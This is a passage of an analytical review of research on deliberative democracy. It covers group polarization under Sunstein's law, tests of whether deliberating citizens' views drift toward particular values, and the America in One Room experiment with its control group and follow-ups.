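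Counting studies is a crude measure because it gives a forty-minute discussion the same weight as a citizens' assembly, and a tiny effect the same weight as a large one. Definitions of polarization also varied across the studies. Among the 53 that looked at opinions, 27 examined whether a group moved toward one extreme, as Sunstein's law predicts, and 19 examined whether it split into opposing camps. Another 24 studies measured hostility toward people on the other side, which can fall without the two sides agreeing any more than before, and 13 of these found that discussion reduced it.

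Advocates of these forums tend to summarize the research more favourably. People Powered, an organization that promotes participatory democracy, concludes in *Impacts of Citizens’ Assemblies*, its digest of nearly 70 studies, that assemblies can help people with more extreme views find common ground. That may well be true of some assemblies, but the review of 80 studies gives a better idea of how often it happens.

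Two other studies looked for Sunstein's law in organized public discussions and did not find it. In *When deliberation produces persuasion rather than polarization*, researchers randomly assigned people to small groups to discuss American fiscal policy, then examined how the mix of views in each group affected its members. The results were inconsistent with the law, and the researchers concluded that participants had persuaded one another. *The law of group polarization revisited* (2026) tests Sunstein's explanation more directly, using transcripts of an online deliberation among young American adults. The transcripts cover 453 combinations of group and issue, with each argument sorted by type. If Sunstein is right, a group that leans one way should produce a lopsided set of arguments and then polarize. In these groups, the initial mix of opinions predicted neither the imbalance in the arguments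 nor the polarization.

Even so, a group that avoids polarization hasn't necessarily reasoned well. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) compares 22 minipublics by how well their members reasoned instead of which way their opinions moved. Reasoning improved where organizers began with group-building activities and gave people plenty of time, and the gains were weaker where members voted. Time and voting are also the clearest differences between citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls, and this evidence suggests they have opposite effects on reasoning.

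## Studies of direction: do views drift toward particular values?

Group polarization scores don't show whether deliberation pushes people to the left or the right. Suppose every group in a poll moved slightly to the left. Groups that started on the right would count as moderating and groups that started on the left as polarizing, so the average score could be close to zero. The pooled results are therefore compatible with a steady drift toward particular values, and researchers have to test for it separately.

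Critics have long suspected such a drift. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner wrote that many advocates of deliberation seemed to care more about getting certain policies than about democracy, and that he sensed "a power grab by the articulate class". In 2010 the progressive economist Dean Baker criticized the discussion materials for a series of public forums on the American budget, pointed out that the forums had a prominent conservative funder, and dismissed them as a "propaganda exercise".

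### Sixty-five survey statements

Gastil and colleagues reasoned that a real bias, intentional or not, should show up as a pattern across many polls on different subjects. Their 65 statements came from deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark, on topics ranging from the war in Iraq to the British monarchy. Participants' average answer had changed significantly on all 65. The organizers had published only results with significant changes, so the researchers had no data on the other statements.

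Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated each statement's outlook on five scales. Cosmopolitanism meant looking at issues across national borders and favouring cooperation with other countries. Egalitarianism was the opposite of support for hierarchy, collectivism was the opposite of individualism, and sustainability meant protecting the welfare of future generations. The liberalism scale ran from conservative to liberal in the American sense, but the researchers labelled it "Zeitgeist" so that coders would follow the written definition and not their own associations.

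They then calculated how much support each statement had gained or lost. If 36 per cent agreed before the event and 51 per cent afterwards, the change was +15. A positive correlation between a value and the change means statements expressing that value tended to gain support. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that large, in the predicted direction, if there were no real relationship.

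| Value | Correlation with change in support | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmopolitanism | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Collectivism | 0.11 | 0.09 as printed, about 0.19 recalculated |
| Liberalism | 0.02 | not significant |
| Sustainability | −0.13 | not significant |

These correlations are weak. Even cosmopolitanism accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between statements (the square of the correlation). It is also the only value to pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and it would fail a two-tailed test, which allows for drift in either direction. With five independent tests, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one would pass by luck if no value drifted. The p-value printed for collectivism looks like an error, since a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements gives about 0.19. The coders also agreed less about collectivism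 than about any other value.

The missing statements probably make the correlations look stronger than they are. For example, if thirty cosmopolitan statements had gained no support, that would be evidence against a drift, but the data would not include them.

Many of the 65 statements also overlap. Twelve concern the European Union or its currency, so one persuasive session on trade could change several answers at once. The cosmopolitan result may largely reflect how British and Danish participants came to feel about Europe.

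The liberalism result counts against Posner, because if organizers wanted left-wing outcomes, they apparently didn't get them. But the sample was only big enough to detect correlations of about 0.25 or more, so the result can't rule out a small bias.

The negative result for sustainability may come from the questions. Eight statements ask which energy option to pursue first, and renewable energy competes with conservation in several of them. If participants switch their first choice from one to the other, one green statement gains support and another loses it. Wang, Fishkin and Luskin (2020), in *Does Deliberation Increase Public‐Spiritedness?*, looked instead at how much people said they would pay. In the Texas electricity polls, participants became more willing to pay for renewable energy, for conservation and for meeting everyone's basic needs. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence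 that deliberation makes people more willing to support policies that help the community at some cost to themselves. That may well be right, but people can say on a questionnaire that they would pay more without having to pay it.

### Beliefs about facts

In their early results, Gastil and colleagues analysed empirical beliefs, opinions or values, and policy recommendations separately. The strongest results were for empirical beliefs, such as the claim that free trade creates jobs. Change in these beliefs had a correlation of 0.43 with cosmopolitanism and 0.53 with collectivism. No value correlated significantly with change in opinions or policy recommendations.

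This suggests that participants' beliefs about the world changed more systematically than their values did. If most of the drift comes from changes in belief, it depends on which facts participants happened to learn, and other facts could have moved them the other way.

But a correlation measures how consistently the changes line up with a value, not how large they are. People's values may have shifted just as far in less consistent directions. With only 19 statements in the opinion group, the researchers could have detected only a large effect. Some of those statements, like the one on the No Child Left Behind Act, hardly concern values. The researchers also thought of the split after seeing the data, and testing five values against three kinds of statement gives fifteen chances of finding a correlation.

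Liberal statements tended to gain support among the empirical beliefs (correlation 0.32) and lose it among the policy recommendations (−0.26). Neither correlation is statistically significant. If the pattern is real, though, participants moved toward more liberal views of the facts and more conservative views on policy, and the two shifts cancelled out in the overall correlation of 0.02.

### Why views might drift

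If the drift toward cosmopolitanism is real, advocates of deliberation would like it to have happened because participants became better informed and the facts favour cooperation with other countries. If that is the reason, the people who learned most should have moved furthest, and people who only read the briefing booklet should have moved nearly as far as those who also discussed it.

Another possibility is that meeting other participants changes people's views more than reading the booklet does. Participants meet people whose lives are unlike their own, which may make it harder to think only of their own town or country. This effect might be especially strong at international events such as Tomorrow's Europe, a 2007 poll conducted in 22 languages. If so, reading alone should change views little, and mixed groups should change their views more than uniform groups given the same materials.

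The drift could also come from priming, where whatever people have just been thinking about has more influence on their next answer. Participants spend a weekend treating one another as equals and discussing what would be good for everyone, so egalitarian and collectivist answers may come to mind more easily on Sunday afternoon. A priming effect should fade within weeks and should also spread to questions that nobody discussed.

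Gastil and colleagues also point out that some conservative principles are uncomfortable to express in a diverse group, such as the view that people are responsible for their own misfortunes when an unemployed man is sitting across the table. The group would then hear lopsided arguments even if its members' opinions were balanced, much as Sunstein's jurors found it easier to argue for larger awards than smaller ones. Researchers could check this by asking people to list their arguments privately and comparing the lists with what they said aloud. If this explanation is right, anonymous discussion should also weaken the drift.

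Posner's explanation was that the organizers want a particular result. The cleanest way to test this would be to have progressive and conservative organizations each prepare a set of materials, then randomly assign participants to one set. Organizers can also influence people without meaning to. Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?* reviewed 92 studies and found substantial evidence that experts affect what participants recommend, partly because experts frame the issue and partly because people defer to authority. The influence was greatest when time was short, the subject was highly technical, or the organizers did not explain how they had chosen the experts. Deliberative polls are short and often technical, so they should be vulnerable to this influence, although their panels of opposing experts offer some protection.

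The people who commission these events seem unlikely to share a left-wing agenda. According to *Does party ideology matter in the commissioning of deliberative mini-publics?*, European governments from across the political spectrum have commissioned them, though Social Democratic governments have commissioned the most. Participants don't always move left either. In America in One Room, Levine notes, Republicans typically moved away from right-wing proposals and Democrats from left-wing ones.

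### Who accepts the invitation

The most recent accusation of bias comes from Webb (2025), whose report *Citizens’ Assemblies*, for the centre-right British think tank Policy Exchange, compared the recommendations of citizens' assemblies with later public votes on the same questions. Voters rejected the recommendation in 58 per cent of cases. The assembly was more progressive than the voters in 88 per cent of them, and the average gap was 25 percentage points.

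There were only 17 cases, but the assembly was the more progressive side in 15. If either side were equally likely to be more progressive, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 850 tries. The gap is probably not luck, but deliberation may not have caused it. Webb compared assembly members with a different set of people, most of whom had heard a political campaign instead of a balanced briefing. Governments also tend to call assemblies to consider reforms, and many voters who feel unsure of a reform vote against it. If most of the reforms were progressive, this caution would make the assemblies look biased. A gap between informed and uninformed opinion is also what Fishkin hoped these forums would reveal.

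Assembly members may also have been more progressive before they arrived. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) separated these prior differences from the effects of deliberation. They studied a 2024 Austrian assembly on wealth inequality, set up by the heiress Marlene Engelhorn, in which fifty residents met over six weekends and decided how to give away €25 million of her money. They surveyed the members, as well as volunteers who had not been selected and a sample of the general public. Comparing members with the other volunteers shows how the assembly affected members' views, and comparing those volunteers with the public shows how people who wanted to join differed from the population.

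The volunteers were already more egalitarian than the public. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means supporting taxes on both wealth and inheritance, they scored about 0.11 higher than similar members of the public. Taking part in the assembly changed that score by 0.0002. It did make members 31 percentage points more likely than the other volunteers to know roughly how much of the country's wealth the richest 1 per cent own. Members also shifted slightly toward wanting wealth spread more evenly, but the shift was only marginally significant and had disappeared eight months later.

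This is a useful warning against crediting deliberation with views people already held. It is weaker evidence that deliberation has no egalitarian effect, because the volunteers who stayed at home already averaged 0.93 on the tax scale and the members had little room to rise. The study also gives some evidence against priming, since six weekends of talk about fairness had no measurable effect on members' views of unemployment benefits, tuition fees or carbon taxes.

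Members did change their minds about how the taxes should work. By the end, 87 per cent favoured a wealth tax that exempted the first €1 million, and 77 per cent favoured the same exemption for inheritances. That proposal was already on the assembly's website and came up repeatedly during the meetings. Members may have found it the most sensible option or settled on the one they had heard most about. Either way, the organizers' choice of material probably helped determine where they converged.

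### When deliberation doesn't favour inclusion

If deliberation reliably broadened people's sympathies, it should increase support for letting foreign residents vote. *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos* (Maier and Bächtiger, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 286 German citizens rated this idea from 0 to 100 at the start and end. The average starting rating was 41, or somewhat opposed. One group read three arguments on each side. A second group read the same six arguments, then wrote replies to one argument for and one against, both presented as comments from other participants. A control group read a neutral text about German elections.

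The group that wrote replies ended up about 5 points less favourable than the control group after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, the difference was 3 points and not statistically significant. People who only read the arguments ended up about 3 points less favourable than the control group after the same adjustment, so writing replies seems to have added little. The safest conclusion is that considering the arguments did not increase support.

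Maier and Bächtiger call the result a clarification effect, meaning that people discovered where they really stood and became firmer in that position. Among those who began with negative views, 37 per cent of the group that wrote replies became more negative, compared with 24 per cent of the control group. On average, though, the sceptics who wrote replies stayed close to where they were, while those in the control group drifted toward the middle, as people often do when they answer carelessly a second time. The researchers estimate that someone who started at 10 would finish at about 11 in the group that wrote replies and about 18 in the control group.

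Shallow thinking doesn't explain the result either. People who wrote replies could list more arguments than the control group, and their reasoning was more complex. Equal democratic rights made up 10 per cent of their arguments, compared with 20 per cent of the control group's. They more often mentioned shared values, language and culture. Many thought foreigners who wanted to vote should become citizens and accept a citizen's obligations along with the rights.

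Nobody in this experiment held a conversation, so it can't show how meeting an immigrant would have affected people's views. Anonymity may also have led people to express views they would have kept to themselves in a group. But Maier and Bächtiger cite an earlier experiment in which university students, who tend to lean left, discussed the same question in person for two hours and did not become more favourable either. They also cite experiments in the United States and Poland in which deliberation about same-sex marriage made people more sceptical of minority rights.

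They interpret these results using a distinction from the philosopher Rainer Forst. On a liberal view of deliberation, good reasons appeal to general principles such as equal rights, so discussion should tend to favour including outsiders. On a communitarian view, good reasons fit the values of a particular community, so discussion should make people clearer about what their community already believes. Germany long tied citizenship to ancestry and culture, so on the communitarian view its citizens might well become more cautious after reflection.

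The communitarian view is hard to refute with evidence from a single country, because almost any result can count as an expression of local values. Researchers would need to put the same question and arguments to people in two countries with different traditions of citizenship. If both groups moved toward giving foreigners the vote, the liberal view would gain support. If each group moved further toward its own country's tradition, careful reflection would be leading people to different conclusions in different countries.

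## A national experiment with a control group, and what remained a year later

Americans who spent a weekend discussing immigration in September 2019 became much more sympathetic to immigrants, whereas the German participants had become no keener on giving foreign residents the vote. The Americans were in Dallas for America in One Room, a deliberative poll on the main issues of the coming presidential election. The poll had a large control group, and the researchers surveyed both groups again over the following year, so it provides some of the best evidence on whether changed views last.

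NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from a national panel, and 523 of them completed the event. Another 844 people formed the control group. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and stayed in the same groups of about thirteen all weekend. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Small-group sessions and sessions with experts each lasted 90 minutes. If each topic had one of each, participants had less than twenty minutes per proposal.

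### Counting the proposals that depolarized

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15 per cent of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans at the other. In each party, most of those who took a side also had to be on the same side as those at the extreme. Repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, qualified easily, with 48 per cent of Republicans answering 10 and 58 per cent of Democrats answering 0.

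Fishkin and colleagues count a proposal as depolarized if the partisan gap (the distance between the two parties' average answers) shrank, or if both averages ended on the same side of the midpoint. The "same side" rule can count a widening gap as depolarization. Suppose Republicans go from 4 to 6 and Democrats from 7 to 9.5. The gap grows from 3 to 3.5, but both parties now favour the proposal and disagree only about how strongly. Fishkin and colleagues also recognize a one-sided form of depolarization, in which one party's average moves toward the midpoint and the other's doesn't.

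Accounts of the experiment give different totals, mainly because they count different things.

| Measure | Proposals, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Gap shrank, as published | 22 |
| Gap shrank, recalculated from the published party averages | 23 |
| Gap shrank by a statistically significant amount | 18 |
| The same, plus one proposal on which both parties ended on the same side | 19 |
| Significant when compared with the control group, including that proposal | 20 |

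The published 22 looks like an error, since the averages show a wider gap on only three proposals: a Green New Deal, more oil and gas production, and taxing capital gains like wages. The additional proposal in the last two rows is rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. The Republican average rose from 4.24 to 6.15 and the Democratic average from 7.16 to 8.56. Both parties ended in favour, but the gap between them did not shrink significantly.

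The figure of 20 is the most useful because it accounts for the control group, whose views barely changed. Of the 21 proposals that did not qualify as extremely polarized, the parties moved significantly closer on only five. Some of that contrast is expected, because a small gap has less room to shrink.

### Narrower gaps without compromise

Average support for reducing the number of refugees who could resettle in the United States fell from 7.05 to 4.72 among Republicans and from 3.30 to 2.39 among Democrats. Both parties became more willing to accept refugees, but Republicans moved more, so the gap shrank from 3.75 to 2.33. Average support for continuing DACA, a programme that protects people whose parents brought them into the country illegally as children, rose from 4.64 to 6.11 among Republicans and from 8.74 to 9.25 among Democrats, which reduced the gap from 4.10 to 3.14. On both proposals,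 Democrats ended further from the middle of the scale than they began.

Opinion moved in the other direction on several plans to redistribute money. One would have given every newborn a government bond to spend on education or other essentials from age eighteen. Support for it fell from 6.82 to 3.51 among Democrats and from 2.68 to 1.35 among Republicans. Support for raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour fell from 8.31 to 6.34 among Democrats and from 3.26 to 2.57 among Republicans. Democrats worried about adding to the national debt and about imposing one wage on places with very different conditions.

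Some of this narrowing is arithmetic, because both parties' averages fell by similar proportions. Each party's average for the newborn bonds fell by about half, and when two averages halve, the gap between them halves too. On the minimum wage, the average fell by 24 per cent among Democrats and 21 per cent among Republicans, and on refugees by 28 and 33 per cent respectively. If everyone moves toward one end of the scale, the party that starts closer to that end has less room to move, so the gap will tend to shrink even if both parties find the arguments equally persuasive.

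The two parties' averages moved in the same direction on 17 of the 23 proposals where the gap between them shrank. On the other six they moved toward each other, but on none of these were both shifts statistically significant. Sometimes only one party moved appreciably. Republican support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, for example, fell from 7.52 to 5.72, while Democratic support stayed at about 1.85.

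So Democrats and Republicans did not meet halfway. That may be to the experiment's credit, because a good argument should persuade people in both parties, whereas a compromise could be mere politeness. But a one-sided booklet or panel would also push both parties the same way. More than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, which makes open pressure unlikely. Participants would have found it harder to notice if the organizers had left out a good argument.

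The participants' personal connections may also have mattered. Only registered voters could take part, which excluded undocumented immigrants, but many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances. Participants could therefore picture specific people whom strict immigration policies would affect. The taxpayers who would pay for newborn bonds remained an abstraction, yet support for the bonds fell, so sympathy for people participants had heard about can't be the whole explanation.

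### The combined policy score

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) tracked overall movement by averaging each person's answers to the 26 polarized proposals. They reversed the scale where necessary so that 0 was always the most liberal answer and 10 the most conservative. For example, someone who answers 10 on continuing DACA scores 0 on that item. The table gives participants' average scores.

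| Area | Before | End of weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Over the weekend, participants moved left in four areas and right on the economy. The overall shift of 0.27 to the left depends heavily on which proposals the organizers chose. Seven of the 26 were economic and only three concerned foreign policy. If each area had counted equally, the shift would have been about 0.40, and an agenda made up mostly of spending plans would probably have produced a shift to the right. Fishkin and colleagues accept that deliberation can move people significantly in either direction, depending on the issues. A single poll is therefore weak evidence about whether deliberation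 generally moves people left or right.

The average also obscures shifts in opposite directions. Among people near the middle of the scale, those who started out more conservative tended to move left and those who started out more liberal tended to move right.

### Why extreme answers soften anyway

Fishkin and colleagues also looked separately at partisans who had started at either extreme of the scale, 0 or 10. On all 26 proposals, the two groups moved closer together, often by a lot. Republicans who had rated reducing refugee numbers a 10 averaged 6.49 after the weekend.

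This is less impressive than it looks, because people selected for extreme answers will usually look more moderate when asked again, even if nothing has happened to them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A woman whose usual answer on refugees is 8 might answer 10 the day after seeing an alarming report from the border, then return to 8 a few weeks later. Another woman with the same usual view might be in a generous mood at the first interview and answer 6. She would never enter the extreme group, so her later return to 8 wouldn't offset the first woman's fall. The ends of the scale add to the effect, because people who answered 10 can't go any higher, so their average can only fall unless they all repeat their first answer.

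A control group deals with this problem because it also includes people who gave extreme first answers. Researchers can select them by the same rule, measure how much they soften without deliberating, and subtract that amount from the softening among participants. After this subtraction, the participants' softening was still significant on all 26 proposals. Deliberation evidently did moderate people with extreme views, though by less than the raw change in their answers.

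The result also goes against what one might expect from research on motivated reasoning, that the most committed partisans would be the hardest to move. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that these partisans may have had the least contact with serious arguments from the other side.

### Feelings toward the other party

People can disagree about policy without disliking each other, so the researchers also asked participants to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Ratings in the control group fell by less than a point. Participants' feelings about their own party changed little.

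Fishkin and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1954 contact hypothesis, which holds that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice if the groups meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate, and have the support of an institution. Participants in Dallas had to agree on questions for the experts, which gave Democrats and Republicans a joint task that didn't require them to agree about policy.

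The people who had given the most extreme policy answers warmed the most. Republicans who began with an extreme answer on at least 16 of the 26 proposals rated Democrats at 5 before the weekend and 29 afterwards. There were only ten of them, and ratings that started at 5 had little room to fall. The 38 Democrats with equally extreme answers raised their rating of Republicans from 8 to 24. Each party's average rating of the other was still well below 50 after the weekend, so people had moved from strong dislike to milder dislike.

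### Ten months later

By July 2020, the participants had lived through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and much of a bitter election campaign. Two thirds of the overall shift in policy score had disappeared. Opinion on immigration, which had moved most, had gone about 70 per cent of the way back, and the move to the right on the economy had almost vanished. Feelings toward the other party had also returned toward their earlier levels.

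Nearly all of the shift on health care remained, but the first months of the pandemic might have changed anyone's views on it. Fishkin and colleagues compared how the two groups had changed since 2019 and concluded that the long-term effects on policy views "appear to wash out".

Summaries of the experiment differ on this point. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants had mostly gone back to their earlier policy views and feelings. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a short account of the 2024 article, also describes a reversion but says the small remaining differences from the control group were still significant, which contradicts the article. *America in One Room*, by Helena, the organization behind the event, goes much further and credits the project with "enduring changes in the sample's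 political values". The researchers' published analysis doesn't support that claim, and they mostly measured policy attitudes rather than values.

### The difference in votes

One large difference remained, in which presidential candidate people preferred. In October 2020, the Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* follow-up reached 463 of the participants and 710 of the controls. Participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 59.5 to 31.3 per cent, a lead of 28.2 points, while Biden led by only 3.8 points in the control group. The difference is much too large to be sampling error. It is also strange, because political scientists usually find votes harder to change than policy opinions, and here the policy opinions had largely reverted.

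Dropout among Trump supporters in the participant group can't account for the gap, because the two groups differed in much the same ways in October 2020 as they had in September 2019. About 11 per cent of participants and 16 per cent of controls did not answer the October survey.

Another problem with this comparison is that the two groups differed from the start. The share with no education beyond high school was 11 points lower among participants than among controls, and the share who were white was 8 points lower. The participant group also had about 3 points more Democrats and 5 points fewer Republicans. If everyone had voted with their party, the party difference alone would have made Biden's lead about 8 points larger among participants than among controls, a third of the actual difference. Participants' policy scores also started 0.33 more liberal than the controls', a larger difference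 than the 0.27 that the weekend produced.

Fishkin and colleagues tried to adjust for these initial differences. Using only the control group, they built a statistical model that predicted a person's 2020 vote from 2019 information, including education, party, policy score and opinions of both candidates. They then applied it to the participants. The predictions were about right for most people, but the model underestimated support for Biden among moderates who leaned slightly left, with initial policy scores between 3 and 5. The errors were largest for those without a college degree. This is better evidence than the raw gap that the weekend changed votes, although no model can adjust for traits that nobody measured.

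They also estimated that the weekend's leftward shift in policy views raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall. For the middle group, the estimate is about 5 points in the paper's table and 6 in its text. Among people who chose one of the two main candidates, Biden's share was 65 per cent for participants and 52 per cent for controls, so by the overall estimate the shift accounts for only about 2 points of a 13-point difference. Even that estimate assumes that nothing unmeasured influenced both the shift and the vote. Someone already growing tired of Trump in September 2019, for example, could have moved left and voted for Biden for that reason.

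The pandemic doesn't seem to explain the rest, because participants and controls with similar initial policy scores gave similar ratings to the federal government's response. Participants also had town-hall discussions with presidential candidates during the event, which might have affected their votes without changing their policy views.

The evidence for greater political engagement is more consistent. Ten months after the event, participants were more likely than controls to think their political opinions were worth listening to, to know which party controlled each house of Congress, and to say they were following the campaign closely. Their knowledge of who controlled Congress had not risen by the end of the weekend, so they must have picked it up later. Fishkin and colleagues call this greater engagement a "civic awakening" and estimate that following the campaign raised participants'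 probability of intending to vote by about 2.5 points. Apart from the knowledge questions, most of these measures are self-reported.

### Later polls in the series

The organizers have since run other polls with the same name and format, some with follow-ups. For one on voting and elections, more than 500 people deliberated online, and the researchers surveyed them and a control group again about three months later. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform gives these percentages for participants.

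| Proposal or goal | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour restoring felons' voting rights on release from prison | 50 | 65 | 58 |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49 | 72 | 59 |
| Favour auditing a random sample of ballots | 57 | 64 | 64 |
| Favour ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 |
| Support making sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 75 | 92 | 85 |

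On four of the five proposals, participants kept between two fifths and three fifths of the original change, and on ballot audits they kept all of it. Some of the movement was again in a direction their own party might not have expected. Republican support for restoring felons' voting rights rose from 35 to 57 per cent, then fell to 48, while Democratic support for audits rose from 43 per cent at the start to 55 per cent three months later.

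These results look much better than those from 2019, for several possible reasons. The follow-up came after three months rather than ten, and concentrating on one subject gave people more time to think about each proposal. Many participants probably also had weaker opinions about ballot audits than about immigration, and fewer friends and commentators pulling them back to their earlier views. The results may also look better because the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports only policy changes that were still significant after three months, which means the table can't show how often changes faded completely.

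The last row is the closest these follow-ups come to a value, since it describes a goal rather than a particular law. It kept more than half of its gain in support. But most people already supported it, and they may just have become more aware of a principle they had always held.

The other sequels provide less evidence. Siu, in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, followed up more than 400 young people who had deliberated in July 2024, once before and once after that year's presidential election. She found "some persistent opinion changes", including a stronger commitment to bipartisan solutions on energy and the environment, and participants also said they were more likely to vote. According to Stanford CDDRL, some of the group's initial shifts were progressive and others conservative. In a question session about an earlier poll on climate and energy, the organizers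 said that people go back to their old opinions "to some degree" when they return to their bubbles (Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy, *America in One Room Climate and Energy*).

### Two readings of the reversion

Suppose a Republican rates cutting refugee numbers at 7 before the weekend, 5 on Sunday and 6.5 the following July. Her move back toward 7 could mean that she lost a better-informed opinion, or that her Sunday answer never reflected what she really thought.

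Fishkin and colleagues favour the explanation that people's opinions reverted because they returned to a worse environment for forming them. People forget arguments, go back to their usual friends and news sources, and hear one side's case for months. If so, the reversion doesn't discredit the answers people gave on Sunday. A juror who has forgotten most of the evidence a year after a trial may doubt her verdict, but she probably had better grounds for the verdict than she has for the doubts. Fishkin and colleagues therefore argue that governments seeking public advice should use the opinions people hold when the arguments are fresh. They accept that reversion is a problem for anyone who hopes to make society as a whole more deliberative.

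On the other reading, the Sunday answer depended on the setting. The woman had just spent a long weekend among friendly strangers, and some had told her about undocumented relatives, which would likely have moved her. At home she thinks again about her town's crowded school, which nobody in her group had mentioned. Her July answer may then reflect more of what she cares about, even though she gave it in a noisier environment. Treating the Sunday answer as her considered view would mean ignoring concerns she had lost sight of during the weekend.

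The two explanations predict different patterns over time. If the setting produced the change, most of it should disappear soon after people get home, even if they hear no new arguments. If the environment they return to erodes the change, the decline should be slower, and fastest on the issues that campaigns fight over. The poll on voting and elections slightly favours the second explanation, because participants kept about half of many changes for three months, longer than a passing mood would last. But the 2019 follow-up asked about policy only once, after ten months, so it can't show whether views returned suddenly or gradually.

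The rise in engagement is ambiguous evidence. Participants followed politics more closely than the controls did and knew more about who held power, yet their policy views still went back. This counts against the idea that the original views came from not paying attention. But people who follow a campaign closely also hear a lot of partisan argument, which is why views went back according to the environmental account.

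Participants' votes matched their policy scores more closely than controls' votes matched theirs. This difference was largest for the scores from July 2020 and smallest for those from the end of the weekend. That is another slight clue that the weekend may not have revealed what participants really wanted, because if it had, their votes might have followed their answers from that weekend more closely. But July was nearer the election, and recent opinions usually predict votes better than old ones.

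Researchers could test the two readings more directly by showing participants, a year later, both of their earlier answers and the arguments they had heard, and asking which answer they now stand by. If most people chose the answer they gave at the end of the weekend, forgetting would plausibly explain why they had reverted. If they remembered the arguments well and still preferred their original answer, it would be hard to argue that the weekend had brought them closer to their own considered views.

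## Experiments that vary who is in the group and what it is asked to do

America in One Room mixed Democrats with Republicans, gave them moderators and a balanced briefing, and never asked them to agree. Researchers have to vary these features separately to find out which of them brought the two parties' views closer together. Most have started by varying who is in the group, because Sunstein's law predicts that like-minded groups will move toward extremes.

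### Like-minded groups in Colorado

In 2005, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie held group discussions with 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met only with others from their own city. Their groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach a decision on each.

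Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, found that the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative on all three issues, as the law predicts. Opinions within the groups also grew more alike, while the division between the two cities widened. If each city's average had been equally likely to move either way on each issue, the chance of all six averages moving outward would have been 1 in 64. The real chance is higher, because the same people answered all three questions and someone who moves left on one issue will often move left on another.

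Sunstein (2009) thinks the stakes are high. He describes like-minded enclaves as a common breeding ground for extreme movements, including terrorist networks.

The Colorado experiment doesn't show that like-mindedness alone caused the polarization. It had no mixed groups for comparison, and mixed groups might have polarized too under the same conditions. Its groups also had to try to reach a joint decision, which gives members a reason to conform. Other researchers object that Sunstein's examples don't meet the standards of a deliberative forum, such as balanced information and moderated discussion. Like-minded groups might not have polarized under those standards.

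### The same rules in different company

In spring 2012, political scientists in Finland tested enclaves under rules close to those of a deliberative poll. They surveyed people around the city of Turku about immigration and scored each person from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most favourable). They left out everyone near the middle, then randomly assigned volunteers to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group that only answered surveys. Each mixed group had four opponents of immigration and four supporters.

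The 207 people who came each attended for one day. They heard a short factual briefing and talked in their groups for a little over three hours. A moderator read them rules on respecting other people's opinions, justifying their own and staying open to other points of view.

| Starting view | Group | Change in average score by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed to immigration | Mixed | +1.8 |
| Opposed | Like-minded | +0.67 |
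| Opposed | Control | +0.49 |
| In favour | Mixed | No significant change |
| In favour | Like-minded | Small rise, barely significant |
| In favour | Control | −0.51 |

The researchers' main finding was that opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only to one another. But opponents in the control group, who stayed at home, moved almost as far as those in the enclaves. The difference was 0.18 points, which could easily be chance with only 42 people in those enclaves. It's safer to conclude that the opponents' enclaves did not polarize. That still counts against the law, which predicts that they would become more hostile.

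Mixed groups clearly affected opponents, who moved about 1.3 points further than the control group, but they didn't bring supporters toward the centre. Supporters in the control group drifted toward the centre, as people with strong views tend to do when they answer a survey twice, but supporters who took part in discussions did not, whoever they talked to. Relative to the control group, the supporters' enclaves therefore polarized by more than their small rise.

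Overall, the event seems to have made people on both sides more favourable to immigration. The briefing may have contributed, because the organizers left out politically controversial material, such as statistics on crime and unemployment, that opponents might have used. The 86 opponents who came were also significantly less hostile to immigration than the 97 who were invited but stayed away. Some participants may simply have given the answers they thought respectable. The researchers doubt that this explains everything, since the surveys were anonymous and opponents in the enclaves continued to become more favourable over the next three weeks, for a total gain of 1.1 points. But the control group did not take the later survey, so nobody knows how much of that gain would have happened anyway.

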